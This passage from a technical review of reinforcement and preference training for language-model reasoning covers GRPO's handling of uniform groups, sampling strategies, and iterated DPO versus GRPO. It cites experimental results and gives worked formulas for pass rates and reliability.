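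The same factor appears in the gradient of the pass rate. Let g_pass be the average of ∇log π(y) over passing outputs and g_fail the average over failing ones. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, the average of ∇log π(y) over all outputs is zero, which means that p · g_pass + (1 − p) · g_fail = 0. The gradient of the pass rate is p · g_pass, and substituting the previous equation turns it into

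∇p = p(1 − p) · (g_pass − g_fail).

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which changes the factor p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an output passes the checker. At p = 0.01, the first factor is about 1/25 of its peak and the second is about 1/5 of its peak.

These are averages over many groups. Within a single mixed group, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove in *ThinkPrior* that the division makes the squared advantages add up to N − 1, however many of the group's outputs pass. If one of eight outputs passes, its advantage is 2.47 and each failure's is −0.35. If four pass, the advantages are 0.94 and −0.94. The squares add up to 7 in both cases. By this measure, an input's difficulty affects only how often it produces a mixed group, not how much that group contributes.

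*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) instead derives an upper limit on the size of GRPO's gradient. The limit grows with the standard deviation of the scores, so it is highest when half the outputs pass. The two results are compatible because they measure different quantities. The absolute advantages, for instance, add up to about 5 when one of eight outputs passes and 7.5 when four do. Neither quantity measures what the model learns, and the experiments below suggest that pass rates of 25%, 50% and 75% are about equally useful.

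### How common uniform groups are, and whether they matter

In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run with eight outputs per problem on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced groups whose outputs all received the same score. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Successful training should cause such a rise, because inputs that the model learns to solve every time stop producing failures.

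All-fail inputs are common too. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of inputs were all-fail while they trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also compared two versions of GRPO at successive checkpoints, dividing each version's test score by the higher of the two scores at that checkpoint. This relative score tended to be lower when the share of all-fail inputs was higher, with a correlation of −0.86.

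That correlation does not show that all-fail inputs limit a model's performance. The causation may run the other way, since a better model solves more problems and therefore has fewer all-fail inputs. Any other difference between the two versions could also affect both quantities. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because one of the two relative scores at each checkpoint equals 1 by construction, and neighbouring checkpoints of the same run resemble each other.

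Changing how training treats these inputs is a better test. Xiong, Yao and colleagues did this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) using Reinforce, an older reinforcement learning method that here weights each output by its raw score, +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. Reinforce does not subtract the group's average score, so a group of outputs that all fail still changes the model. The update lowers the probability of every output in the group but does not indicate which outputs should replace them.

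On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.9% after Reinforce and 56.3% after GRPO. Reinforce reached 56.4% when it dropped uniform groups, in which every output gets the same score. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern, with 24.2%, 28.4% and 28.5% respectively. Based on their ablations, Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to ignoring groups in which every output fails, and very little to dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO ignores all uniform groups but still uses compute to generate them.

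### Filtering, predicting and sampling more

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling. It draws 16 outputs for each input, drops the inputs where all of them pass or all fail, and keeps sampling other inputs until the batch is full. Every update then uses the same number of informative inputs. Without this step, inputs whose outputs all score the same would shrink the average update and make it noisier. When the developers added dynamic sampling to a version of GRPO that already had four other changes, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of the five changes, although the gains might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

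DAPO has to generate more outputs than it trains on. In a smaller experiment by Sha and colleagues, it generated 8,256 outputs and trained on 3,840. Most of the unused outputs belonged to uniform groups, and the rest were surplus mixed groups from the last refill.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the more serious objection that a fixed group size makes the filter usually discard hard inputs. With 16 outputs, an input with a 1% pass rate gets no correct output 85% of the time, so training concentrates on inputs of medium difficulty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) adds that dynamic sampling amplifies advantages unevenly, and responds by increasing the advantage of correct outputs on hard inputs.

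Trainers can avoid some wasted computation by choosing inputs before generating outputs. GRESO, a method described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), skips inputs whose past scores suggest that all their outputs will get the same score again. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) describes other methods, some of which favour inputs with a high p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, while others train a second network to find inputs with a pass rate near one half.

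Training starts with no past scores, so Sha and colleagues had a smaller model answer every input 16 times and used its pass rates as first guesses about the larger model. They count each guess as only four observations, because it describes a different model, and update it with the larger model's results. Their selector also accounts for uncertainty about the pass rate. If the rate is known to be one half, there is a 99% chance that a group of eight answers will include both passes and failures. If all rates are equally likely, the average is still one half, but the chance drops to 78%.

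Over sixteen runs with each method, these first guesses reduced uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55%, compared with the same selector starting from no information. Accuracy on a mathematics test changed by 0.68 points, well within the uncertainty. Combined with DAPO, the method generated 10.6% fewer outputs, or about 875 fewer per run, and reached the same average accuracy. It also required 4,000 outputs from the smaller model, but other runs can reuse those.

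Any method of this kind depends on estimates of difficulty, which are noisy. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tried to identify which of 1,023 MATH problems a small model solved at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two evaluations as the number of problems both flagged divided by the number either flagged. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples. Difficulty also changes as the model trains. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that predictors trained on past results describe the model before its latest update, so they train theirs to forecast the next step.

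An all-fail result is therefore weak evidence that an input is out of reach. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems that had been set aside because they earned no reward during training. In a later evaluation with 128 samples per problem, 116 of the 218 were solved at least once. They also studied problems that earlier work had called unlearnable because the model occasionally solved them but hardly improved. Performance on these problems did improve, but at about a third of the rate for problems labelled learnable.

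Sampling more from hard inputs can produce more inputs where the scores differ. Zhang, Han and colleagues draw eight outputs per input, then draw two more at a time for each input with no passing output, until one passes or the shared sampling budget runs out. This increased the share of inputs with at least one correct output by 26%. The full method used about 48% less computing power than GRPO and matched or slightly improved its accuracy. Most of that reduction came from training on an average of 4.6 outputs per input instead of 16, so it does not show how much the extra samples helped. The number of samples needed also grows quickly with difficulty. An input with pass rate p needs an average of 1/p samples to produce its first correct output, or 100 samples at a pass rate of 1%.

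### Restarting where the model goes wrong

Inputs that the model nearly always solves yield too few incorrect outputs. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times.

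For each problem in the second group, they took one wrong solution and cut it off at nine points. They measured how often the model reached the right answer from each cut and kept the cut with a success rate closest to 50%. They then trained the model on the problem followed by this partial solution, so it had to recover from a mistake already under way. The model now failed about half the time on problems it had almost always solved.

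The results are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training inputs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems | 40.7% |
| The 2,898 problems solved at most 120 times in 128 | 41.7% |
| 2,147 new problems with a pass rate near 50% | 44.0% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, restarted from failures | 44.5% |

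Ordinary training on the nearly solved problems barely helped, while restarting from failures did about as well as training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems. Choosing cuts with success rates near 25% or 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, so the exact target rate matters little. One small drawback was that the trained models also became more likely to abandon a correct start.

The 2,898 less reliable problems had pass rates from 0 to 94%, and many of them must have produced groups with mixed scores, yet training on them gained only 1.1 points. Features other than mixed scores probably also affect how much a model can learn from a problem.

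The method needs at least one recorded failure, so it cannot use the 2,455 problems that the model always solved. Inputs where every output fails have no correct output to start from, so the signal has to come from elsewhere. For example, *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses worked solutions for those inputs only.

### Is reinforcement learning only a data filter?

If GRPO learns only from inputs with mixed results, its advantage over supervised training might come from the choice of inputs and not from the loss. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* for models that read both images and text. They sampled eight outputs per input and ran supervised training only on inputs with mixed results. On images and descriptions unlike those used in training, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.41% accuracy, compared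 with 59.48% for GRPO and 57.62% for supervised training on all inputs.

The best filter, however, removed only the all-fail inputs and kept the all-pass ones, which GRPO's filter drops. It raised the average to 62.10%. Lu and colleagues also trained on reference answers, not on the model's own outputs. Training on reference answers to all-fail inputs pushes the model towards text that it rarely or never produces, which may be why those inputs did so much damage. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains only on the model's own outputs.

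In mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that drew fresh outputs at every iteration and limited the size of each update averaged 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3%. Iterated DPO, run in a separate codebase, reached 48.8%. Its gap with GRPO is much wider than the one Lanchantin and colleagues found for their versions of DPO, which is a reason to be cautious about applying GRPO results to preference training.

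Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested the filter explanation by giving GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning the same inputs and checker. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. In each problem, the model must apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and give a single number. In one hard example, it must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones and then those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower median, which is 652.

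Chaudhry sampled eight outputs per problem from the initial model and called a problem easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems spread across the three tiers, and the 73 problems from the spread set that had produced mixed results.

Fine-tuning used 192 outputs per problem, all drawn once from the initial model. GRPO generated its outputs during training, eight at a time over 300 steps. On the sets of 100 problems, both methods had 19,200 outputs. Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning settings in 27 trial runs and used a single published recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the fine-tuning results. Every model then answered the same 300 new problems, 100 from each tier. The figures are averages over three runs.

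| Training set | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 problems across tiers | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 problems with mixed results | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The initial model scored 67.3%. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that restricting fine-tuning to the 73 mixed inputs would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with all 100 problems. This difference may be noise, since running the same model on another machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, but there is no sign that the restriction helped.

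The same restriction changed GRPO's accuracy by only one point. The filter account predicts this, because GRPO already ignores groups whose outputs all get the same score. On the set of 100 problems across tiers, the share of such groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25.

Hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain over the initial model after training across tiers and 76% after training on the 73 mixed inputs. On the 100 hard test problems, the initial model scored 29.0%, the fine-tuned models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. The initial model already solved 92% of the easy problems, which left little room for improvement. GRPO's gains came from solving problems more reliably, not from solving new ones, because the initial model had already solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts.

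Fine-tuning may have done badly on hard problems because its training data contained so few solutions to them. Chaudhry kept every correct output, so most of the data came from problems that the initial model often solved. Only 595 of the 7,961 training examples for the problem set that spanned tiers came from its 34 hard problems. GRPO instead draws eight outputs each time it uses a problem and gives a rare success a large advantage. Limiting the number of examples from each problem might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

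Differences in score are useful only if they follow differences in quality. Two control runs replaced the correctness score. Rewarding any complete output that stated a final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7% accuracy, and rewarding outputs at random gave 47.7%, compared with 78.7% for the matching run with correct scoring. With coin-flip scores, 99% of groups of eight outputs contain different scores, so nearly every input in the random run produced an update, yet accuracy fell almost 20 points below the initial model's. Each control was a single run, but the effect is large.

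Output length complicates the comparison. Any output that reached 4,352 tokens scored zero, and GRPO's models wrote longer solutions, so they hit this limit more often. Chaudhry recalculated the results, counting every truncated fine-tuning output as correct and every truncated GRPO output as wrong, and GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's outputs, too many to draw a conclusion about harder tasks.

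Chaudhry also repeated fine-tuning for three rounds on the 73 mixed inputs, drawing new outputs from the updated model each time. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO learning from failures, refreshing its outputs 300 times instead of three, using a higher learning rate, or drawing more outputs on this set.

These results count against the strong form of the filter claim, since a supervised method trained on the inputs that are informative for GRPO did not match GRPO's results. A weaker form remains plausible, because GRPO's filter changes with the model at every step, and so do the outputs that GRPO learns from. Xiong and colleagues' fine-tuning also drew new outputs continually, from about 860,000 problems, and nearly matched GRPO, whereas Chaudhry's main comparison used one batch of outputs for at most 100 problems.

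The evidence against the strong claim comes from one model on one synthetic task, and the fine-tuning recipe barely improved on the initial model with any of the three training sets. Chaudhry did not test fine-tuning with fresh outputs at every step. That test would show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning from failures.

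## What do repeated rounds add to a single round?

Three rounds of fine-tuning closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment, though the iterated run also took more training steps. The evidence on preference training is more detailed, because several groups measured accuracy after every round and compared extra rounds with extra data.

### What changes from one round to the next

At the start of each round, the updated model writes new outputs for the training inputs, so it trains on its own mistakes rather than its predecessor's. In Pang and colleagues' version of the loop, the updated model also becomes the new reference model, which resets every margin in the DPO loss to zero.

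Repeated rounds also change which inputs have both passing and failing outputs. An input with a 1% pass rate has a 26% chance of yielding at least one passing output among 30. If training on other inputs raises its pass rate to 5%, that chance becomes 79%, so the input may be used for training in a later round. Other inputs drop out as their pass rates rise. The chance that all 30 outputs pass is 4% at a pass rate of 90% and 74% at 99%.

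The wrong outputs needed for preference pairs can run out quickly. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues obtained about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On GSM8K the number stayed between 55,000 and 60,000, but wrong solutions may still have been scarce. They formed ten pairs per problem and reused solutions when there were too few correct or wrong ones, so a single wrong solution could be the loser in all ten. To find more wrong solutions, they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 in the first two rounds to 1.3 in the last two.

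### Accuracy after each round

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat separately on three datasets. They sampled 30 outputs per input on GSM8K and ARC, and 20 on MATH.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| After round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| After round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| After round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
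| After round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

The first round produced 63% to 79% of the total gain on each dataset. ARC has no human-written solutions, so questions that the model never answered correctly dropped out of training, and the gains on ARC came entirely from the model's own outputs. Accuracy rose even though some of the winning solutions must have been lucky guesses, since most questions have only four options.

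Pang and colleagues tested on GSM8K whether later rounds help only because they supply more pairs. The ordinary first round reached 73.1%, and a second round raised this to 78.0%. A single round with twice as many pairs per problem reached 74.8%, so the extra pairs reproduced 1.7 of the 4.9 points that the second round added. A stricter control would also have doubled the number of solutions sampled from the initial model, to 60 per problem.

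Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, ran a control of that kind. They trained Llama3-8B to write database queries and programs and to solve mathematics problems, and checked its outputs by executing the code or matching the answer. Their loss is a variant of DPO that adjusts token probabilities where the model is unsure. Winners came from the model in training, from the version before its supervised training, or from reference answers. The table gives the results on BIRD, a database-query benchmark, and on two sets of programming problems.

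| Training | BIRD | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 54.2% | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| One round, twice the outputs | 54.2% | 47.3% | 58.0% |
| One round, three times the outputs | 55.1% | 47.8% | 58.8% |
| Two rounds | 54.6% | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| Three rounds | 56.1% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from iteration, not from the volume of data, but their figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the three benchmarks, tripling the outputs in one round gives 53.9%, and training for three rounds gives 54.1%. Their main results list a higher HumanEval score after three rounds (49.0%), which would raise the three-round average to 54.7%. Even then, sampling more in a single round achieves over half of the gain from the two additional rounds.

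### How fresh the outputs need to be

The effects of extra data and fresh data are easier to separate when only the age of the outputs varies. Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often training updates the model that generates the outputs. Offline DPO generates all outputs with the initial model. Semi-online DPO copies the current weights into the generating model every 10 or 100 training steps, and online DPO does so at every step. Each preference pair contains one passing and one failing solution, both chosen at random. All runs began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the figures are accuracies averaged over 50 solutions per problem.

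| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half to two thirds of the improvement on Math500 and about half on NuminaMath. Refreshing the outputs every 100 steps did as well as refreshing them every step. The last four rows differ by at most 1.7 points on Math500, which is too little to rank them, because each figure has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points. So the outputs need to be regenerated as the model changes, but not at every step.

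Regular refreshing may also prevent some of the harm that ordinary DPO can do. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding the likelihood term that had helped so much on GSM8K. In their runs, the winners' probabilities did not fall much even without it.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that fresh outputs explain only part of the advantage of iterating. They compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterated DPO on dialogue data, starting both from the same human-style comparisons, and the iterated version performed better. It trains a separate preference model to label new outputs, and that model judged outputs more accurately than the language model trained with offline DPO did. This difference in accuracy may explain part of the advantage on dialogue, but it cannot account for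 Lanchantin and colleagues' results, because the same answer matcher labelled the offline and the refreshed outputs.

Average accuracy therefore depended more on whether the outputs came from a recent version of the model than on whether the loss was DPO or GRPO. This is a good reason to apply GRPO findings to DPO that draws new outputs often, but a weaker reason to apply them to iterated DPO with long rounds, such as those of Pang and colleagues, who trained for up to 5,000 steps before drawing new outputs.

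Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on about 8,000 MATH problems, using pass/fail pairs. The model's average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Four models that other groups had trained from the same initial model, using reinforcement learning and correctness scores, averaged between 43.7% and 48.7%.

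The results agree less closely than these averages suggest. On MATH500, the iterated DPO model scored 74.8% and the four reinforcement learning models scored 76.2% to 80.4%. The DPO model made up the difference mostly on AMC23, where it beat the best of them by 7.5 points, or three problems out of 40. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with the same initial model, GRPO scored 7.5 points higher than iterated DPO. Iterated DPO clearly takes less compute, though. Tu and colleagues needed about a day on four GPUs, while one of the reinforcement learning runs took a day and a half on 32 faster ones.

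GRPO results therefore seem a fair guide to the average accuracy iterated DPO can reach, give or take several points. Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues compared the coverage of the two methods, so we would have to assume that GRPO findings about which inputs a model can solve at all also hold for iterated DPO.

### What perfect rounds would do

An idealised calculation helps to show where the benefit of repeated rounds comes from. Take the penalised objective behind DPO, with a pass/fail score, a KL penalty of strength b, and the previous round's model as the reference. Its exact solution multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/b) in each round:

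p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/b) · p / (1 − p).

After t rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of e^(t/b). The table uses b = 1, so each round multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Rounds | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.000001 | Start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.027 | 0.0000027 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.069 | 0.0000074 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.00015 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.022 | 0 |
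| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 |

A pass rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Five rounds multiply these odds by e^5, or about 148, giving odds of 1.5 to 1 and a pass rate of 0.60. If the model solves an input once in a million attempts, the odds grow by the same factor each round, but the pass rate takes about fourteen rounds to exceed one half. If the initial pass rate is exactly zero, it stays at zero after any number of rounds.

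If each round is solved exactly, t rounds at strength b multiply the odds by e^(t/b), so one round at strength b/t would produce the same model. For example, five rounds at b = 1 are equivalent to one round at b = 0.2. Any practical benefit of repetition must therefore come from the ways real training departs from this ideal.

The most important difference in practice is that each round uses a finite sample. At a pass rate of 0.01, 30 outputs contain 0.3 passing ones on average. If two rounds raise the rate to 0.069, 30 outputs contain about two. A later round therefore has more passing outputs to learn from, while a single round has only the initial model's few. But this process needs a passing output to begin. For the one-in-a-million input, fourteen rounds of 30 outputs would find one only 0.04% of the time if nothing else raised the rate.

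DPO on pass/fail pairs sets no finite target for the margin, so how far the model moves in a round depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as the penalty. Under the ideal formula, Pang and colleagues' penalty of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 in one round. In their first round on GSM8K, the odds implied by average accuracy grew by a factor of 2.2. Average accuracy on test problems is not the pass rate on a single training input, but the two factors differ so much that the formula clearly does not predict the size of a real step.

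The calculation also treats each input separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one input can raise or lower the pass rate on another, including one where every output failed. The column of zeros therefore covers only what the ideal update can achieve with an input's own scores, and does not rule out improvement from training on other inputs.

### Mroueh's recursion for GRPO

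Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives a similar formula for GRPO without clipping. It assumes that training solves each round's objective exactly and that the initial model remains the reference throughout. If p_ref is the initial model's pass rate on an input and p_n is the rate after n rounds, then

p_n / (1 − p_n) = [p_ref / (1 − p_ref)] · exp( 1 / (β · √(p_(n−1)(1 − p_(n−1)) + ε)) ).

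Here β is the strength of the KL penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The square root appears because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The advantages of a pass and a failure therefore differ by 1 over the standard deviation, whereas they differed by 1 in the previous calculation. At β = 1, the exponential is about 7.4 when the previous pass rate was 0.5 and about 23,000 when it was 0.01.

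In every round, the exponential multiplies the initial odds, so the gains do not compound. If the pass rate settles, it does so at a fixed point, where the formula returns the rate it was given. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref when p_ref is strictly between 0 and 1, because the exponential is always greater than 1. An input with an initial pass rate of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero odds still gives zero.

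Keeping the reference fixed matters a lot when the penalty is strong. With β = 5, ε = 0.00001 and an initial pass rate of 0.01, the recursion gives pass rates of 0.070, 0.022, 0.038 and 0.028 in the first four rounds and settles near 0.031. If the reference moved each round, as in the earlier calculation, the same penalty would multiply the odds by only 1.22 a round, but the pass rate would exceed one half after 23 rounds. With β = 5 and an initial rate of 0.001, the recursion doesn't settle. The pass rate jumps to 0.35, falls back to 0.0015 and keeps swinging. These differences hardly matter when the penalty is weak. At β = 1, the recursion raises the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.996 in one round.

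Mroueh checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with β = 0.1. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions, measured with 50 samples per question, rose from 21% to 37.5%. In a few randomly chosen questions, the success rate quickly reached 100% on some, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those that began with no successes. The average distance from the predicted fixed points shrank and then levelled off.

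This is fairly loose support. At β = 0.1, the exponential is at least e^20, or about 485 million, so the recursion predicts near-certain success on any question with even one success in 50 samples. The model also never trained on these test questions, so any improvement on them had to come through shared parameters, which the recursion leaves out.

### Why the gains shrink

Part of the slowdown is arithmetic. In the table of perfect rounds, the odds grow by the same factor every round, but an input that starts at 0.3 gains 0.24 in the first round, 0.22 in the second, and then less and less as it approaches 1. On GSM8K, however, the factor itself fell. The odds implied by Pang and colleagues' accuracies grew by a factor of 2.2 in the first round, then by 1.3, 1.2 and 1.03. Some of that decline could be because the problems still unsolved after a few rounds tend to be the hardest.

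Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of training problems limits what further rounds can add. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide a suggestive comparison in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*. They first trained two models on pairs labelled with answers from GPT-4o. In later rounds, they instead counted a solution as correct if it agreed with the most common answer among the model's own samples. Llama-3.1-8B received new problems in every round, while Mathstral-7B reused the same ones. The figures are accuracies on MATH.

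| Round | Llama-3.1-8B, new problems | Mathstral-7B, same problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Own answers, round 1 | 55.9% | 67.8% |
| Own answers, round 2 | 56.6% | 68.6% |
| Own answers, round 3 | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| Own answers, round 4 | 57.4% | – |
| Own answers, round 5 | 57.8% | – |

Llama kept improving by about half a point a round, whereas Mathstral stopped improving after two rounds. The models are hard to compare directly because they differ in strength and trained on different collections of problems. Mathstral also failed to improve when Jiao and colleagues gave it problems from Llama's collection. In their programming runs, scores on the APPS problems also rose, from 17.4% to 18.0% and then 19.1%, as they added new problem sets.

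Gains also level off after a few rounds in other experiments. Across six benchmarks, Li, Liu and colleagues' version of Llama3-8B gained 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4 points in successive rounds, and its accuracy on BIRD had flattened by the sixth round. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes iterated preference training for rewriting formal proofs, for example to make them shorter. One measure of quality peaked in the second round and two in the third, after which performance stalled or declined. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that once the model had learned the most common and useful rewrites, later rounds offered narrower and noisier examples.

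The checker can also limit what repeated rounds add. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compares several ways of selecting a model's GSM8K solutions over five rounds, mostly with supervised training. When only the final answer had to be right, accuracy levelled off near 86% after the second round. When the reasoning also had to pass verification, accuracy reached 91.0%. With no check, accuracy fell below its starting level by the third round. All these runs began with the same 7,473 problems, so a fixed set of inputs cannot by itself explain why accuracy levelled off near 86% with answer checking. Adding DPO to the reasoning check raised accuracy by only another 0.2 points.

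Repeated rounds also make a model's outputs less varied. A perfect update would preserve the relative probabilities of all passing outputs, but a real round can reinforce only those it happened to draw, which makes the next round more likely to draw similar ones. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens. Entropy fell substantially during all their mathematics runs except offline DPO, where they measured it on outputs from the initial model and so could not have detected a fall. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably solve the problem.

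Tu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, sampling at a higher temperature. They used 0.7 for the first three rounds, then either stayed at 0.7 or raised the temperature to 1.0 for rounds four and five and to 1.2 after that. Average accuracy at each stage was as follows.

| Temperature | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | 44.5% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
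| Raised from round 4 | 44.5% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Raising the temperature gave an advantage of about two points over a fixed temperature from the fifth round on. Chance may account for some of that advantage, since the fixed-temperature run jumped by 1.9 points in a single round. The final model came from the sixth round, the best of those listed.

Separately, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for three rounds, using a learned reward model to choose the pairs. On MATH500, accuracy with a single answer was 64.2% before training and 71.8%, 73.0% and 75.0% after successive rounds. Accuracy with a majority vote over 64 answers was 78.4% before training, then 81.4%, 80.6% and 81.0%. After the first round, single-answer accuracy kept improving but majority-vote accuracy did not. The later rounds seem to have made the model give its most common answer more often, without improving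 that answer much.

Finally, a model can drift far from where it started, because when each round adopts a new reference, the KL penalty limits the movement within that round but not the total. *Mining or Synthesis?* argues that picking the best of many samples increases the drift, because the winners are less typical of the previous round's model. Li, Liu and colleagues kept the original reference throughout, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO with a fixed reference was more prone to a collapse in output length, and validation scores fell along with it.

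Longer training can undo earlier gains. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) tracks repeated self-training of a seven-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final score averaged 0.165 below its peak with GRPO and 0.176 below with Reinforce. With each method, more than a third of the runs ended more than 0.2 below their peak. These were not preference-training runs. The declines in *ImProver 2* and in Tu and colleagues' seventh round came after the gains had slowed. Still, all these declines give developers a reason to save the model from every round and use held-out problems to choose among the saved versions.

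## How much more reliable does the trained model become?

Pang, Lanchantin, Tu and their colleagues measured repeated rounds mainly by average accuracy, which doesn't show how consistently a trained model solves any one input. Suppose two models each average 60% over a set of inputs. One solves every input 60% of the time, so its pass^4, the chance that four independent attempts at an input all succeed, is only 13%. The other always solves 60% of the inputs and never solves the rest, so its pass^4 is 60%.

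For an average accuracy m, pass^k is lowest, at m^k, when all inputs have the same pass rate, and highest, at m, when every input's pass rate is 0 or 1. Lanchantin and colleagues' best DPO run on Math500 raised accuracy from 47.4% to 58.9%, but pass^4 could have been anywhere from 5% to 47% before training and from 12% to 59% afterwards.

With two attempts there is an exact relation. For any pass rate p,

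p² + [1 − (1 − p)²] = 2p,

so pass^2 and pass@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy. If training raises the average by five points and leaves pass@2 unchanged, pass^2 must rise by ten.

Average success rates can hide large differences in reliability between current models. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5's average success rate is 9 points higher than that of Kimi-K3, an open-weight model. The gap grows to 30 points when a task counts as solved only if all 20 attempts succeed. Kimi-K3 solves 17.60% of tasks by that measure.

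### Learning to use the Z3 solver

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measured pass^4 before and after preference training in three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models were trained to answer questions using Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

One question asks whether Tom will rent at the Olive Garden, where the deposit is at least $2,000. Renting requires a deposit below $1,500. The model writes these premises as a program, adds a claim, and uses Z3 to check for a contradiction. Adding the claim that Tom rents there produces a contradiction, so that claim is false. The untrained 4B model tested only the claim that Tom does not rent there. Z3 found no contradiction, which would also happen if the premises left the matter open, and the model wrongly answered "uncertain".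 The trained model tested both claims and answered correctly.

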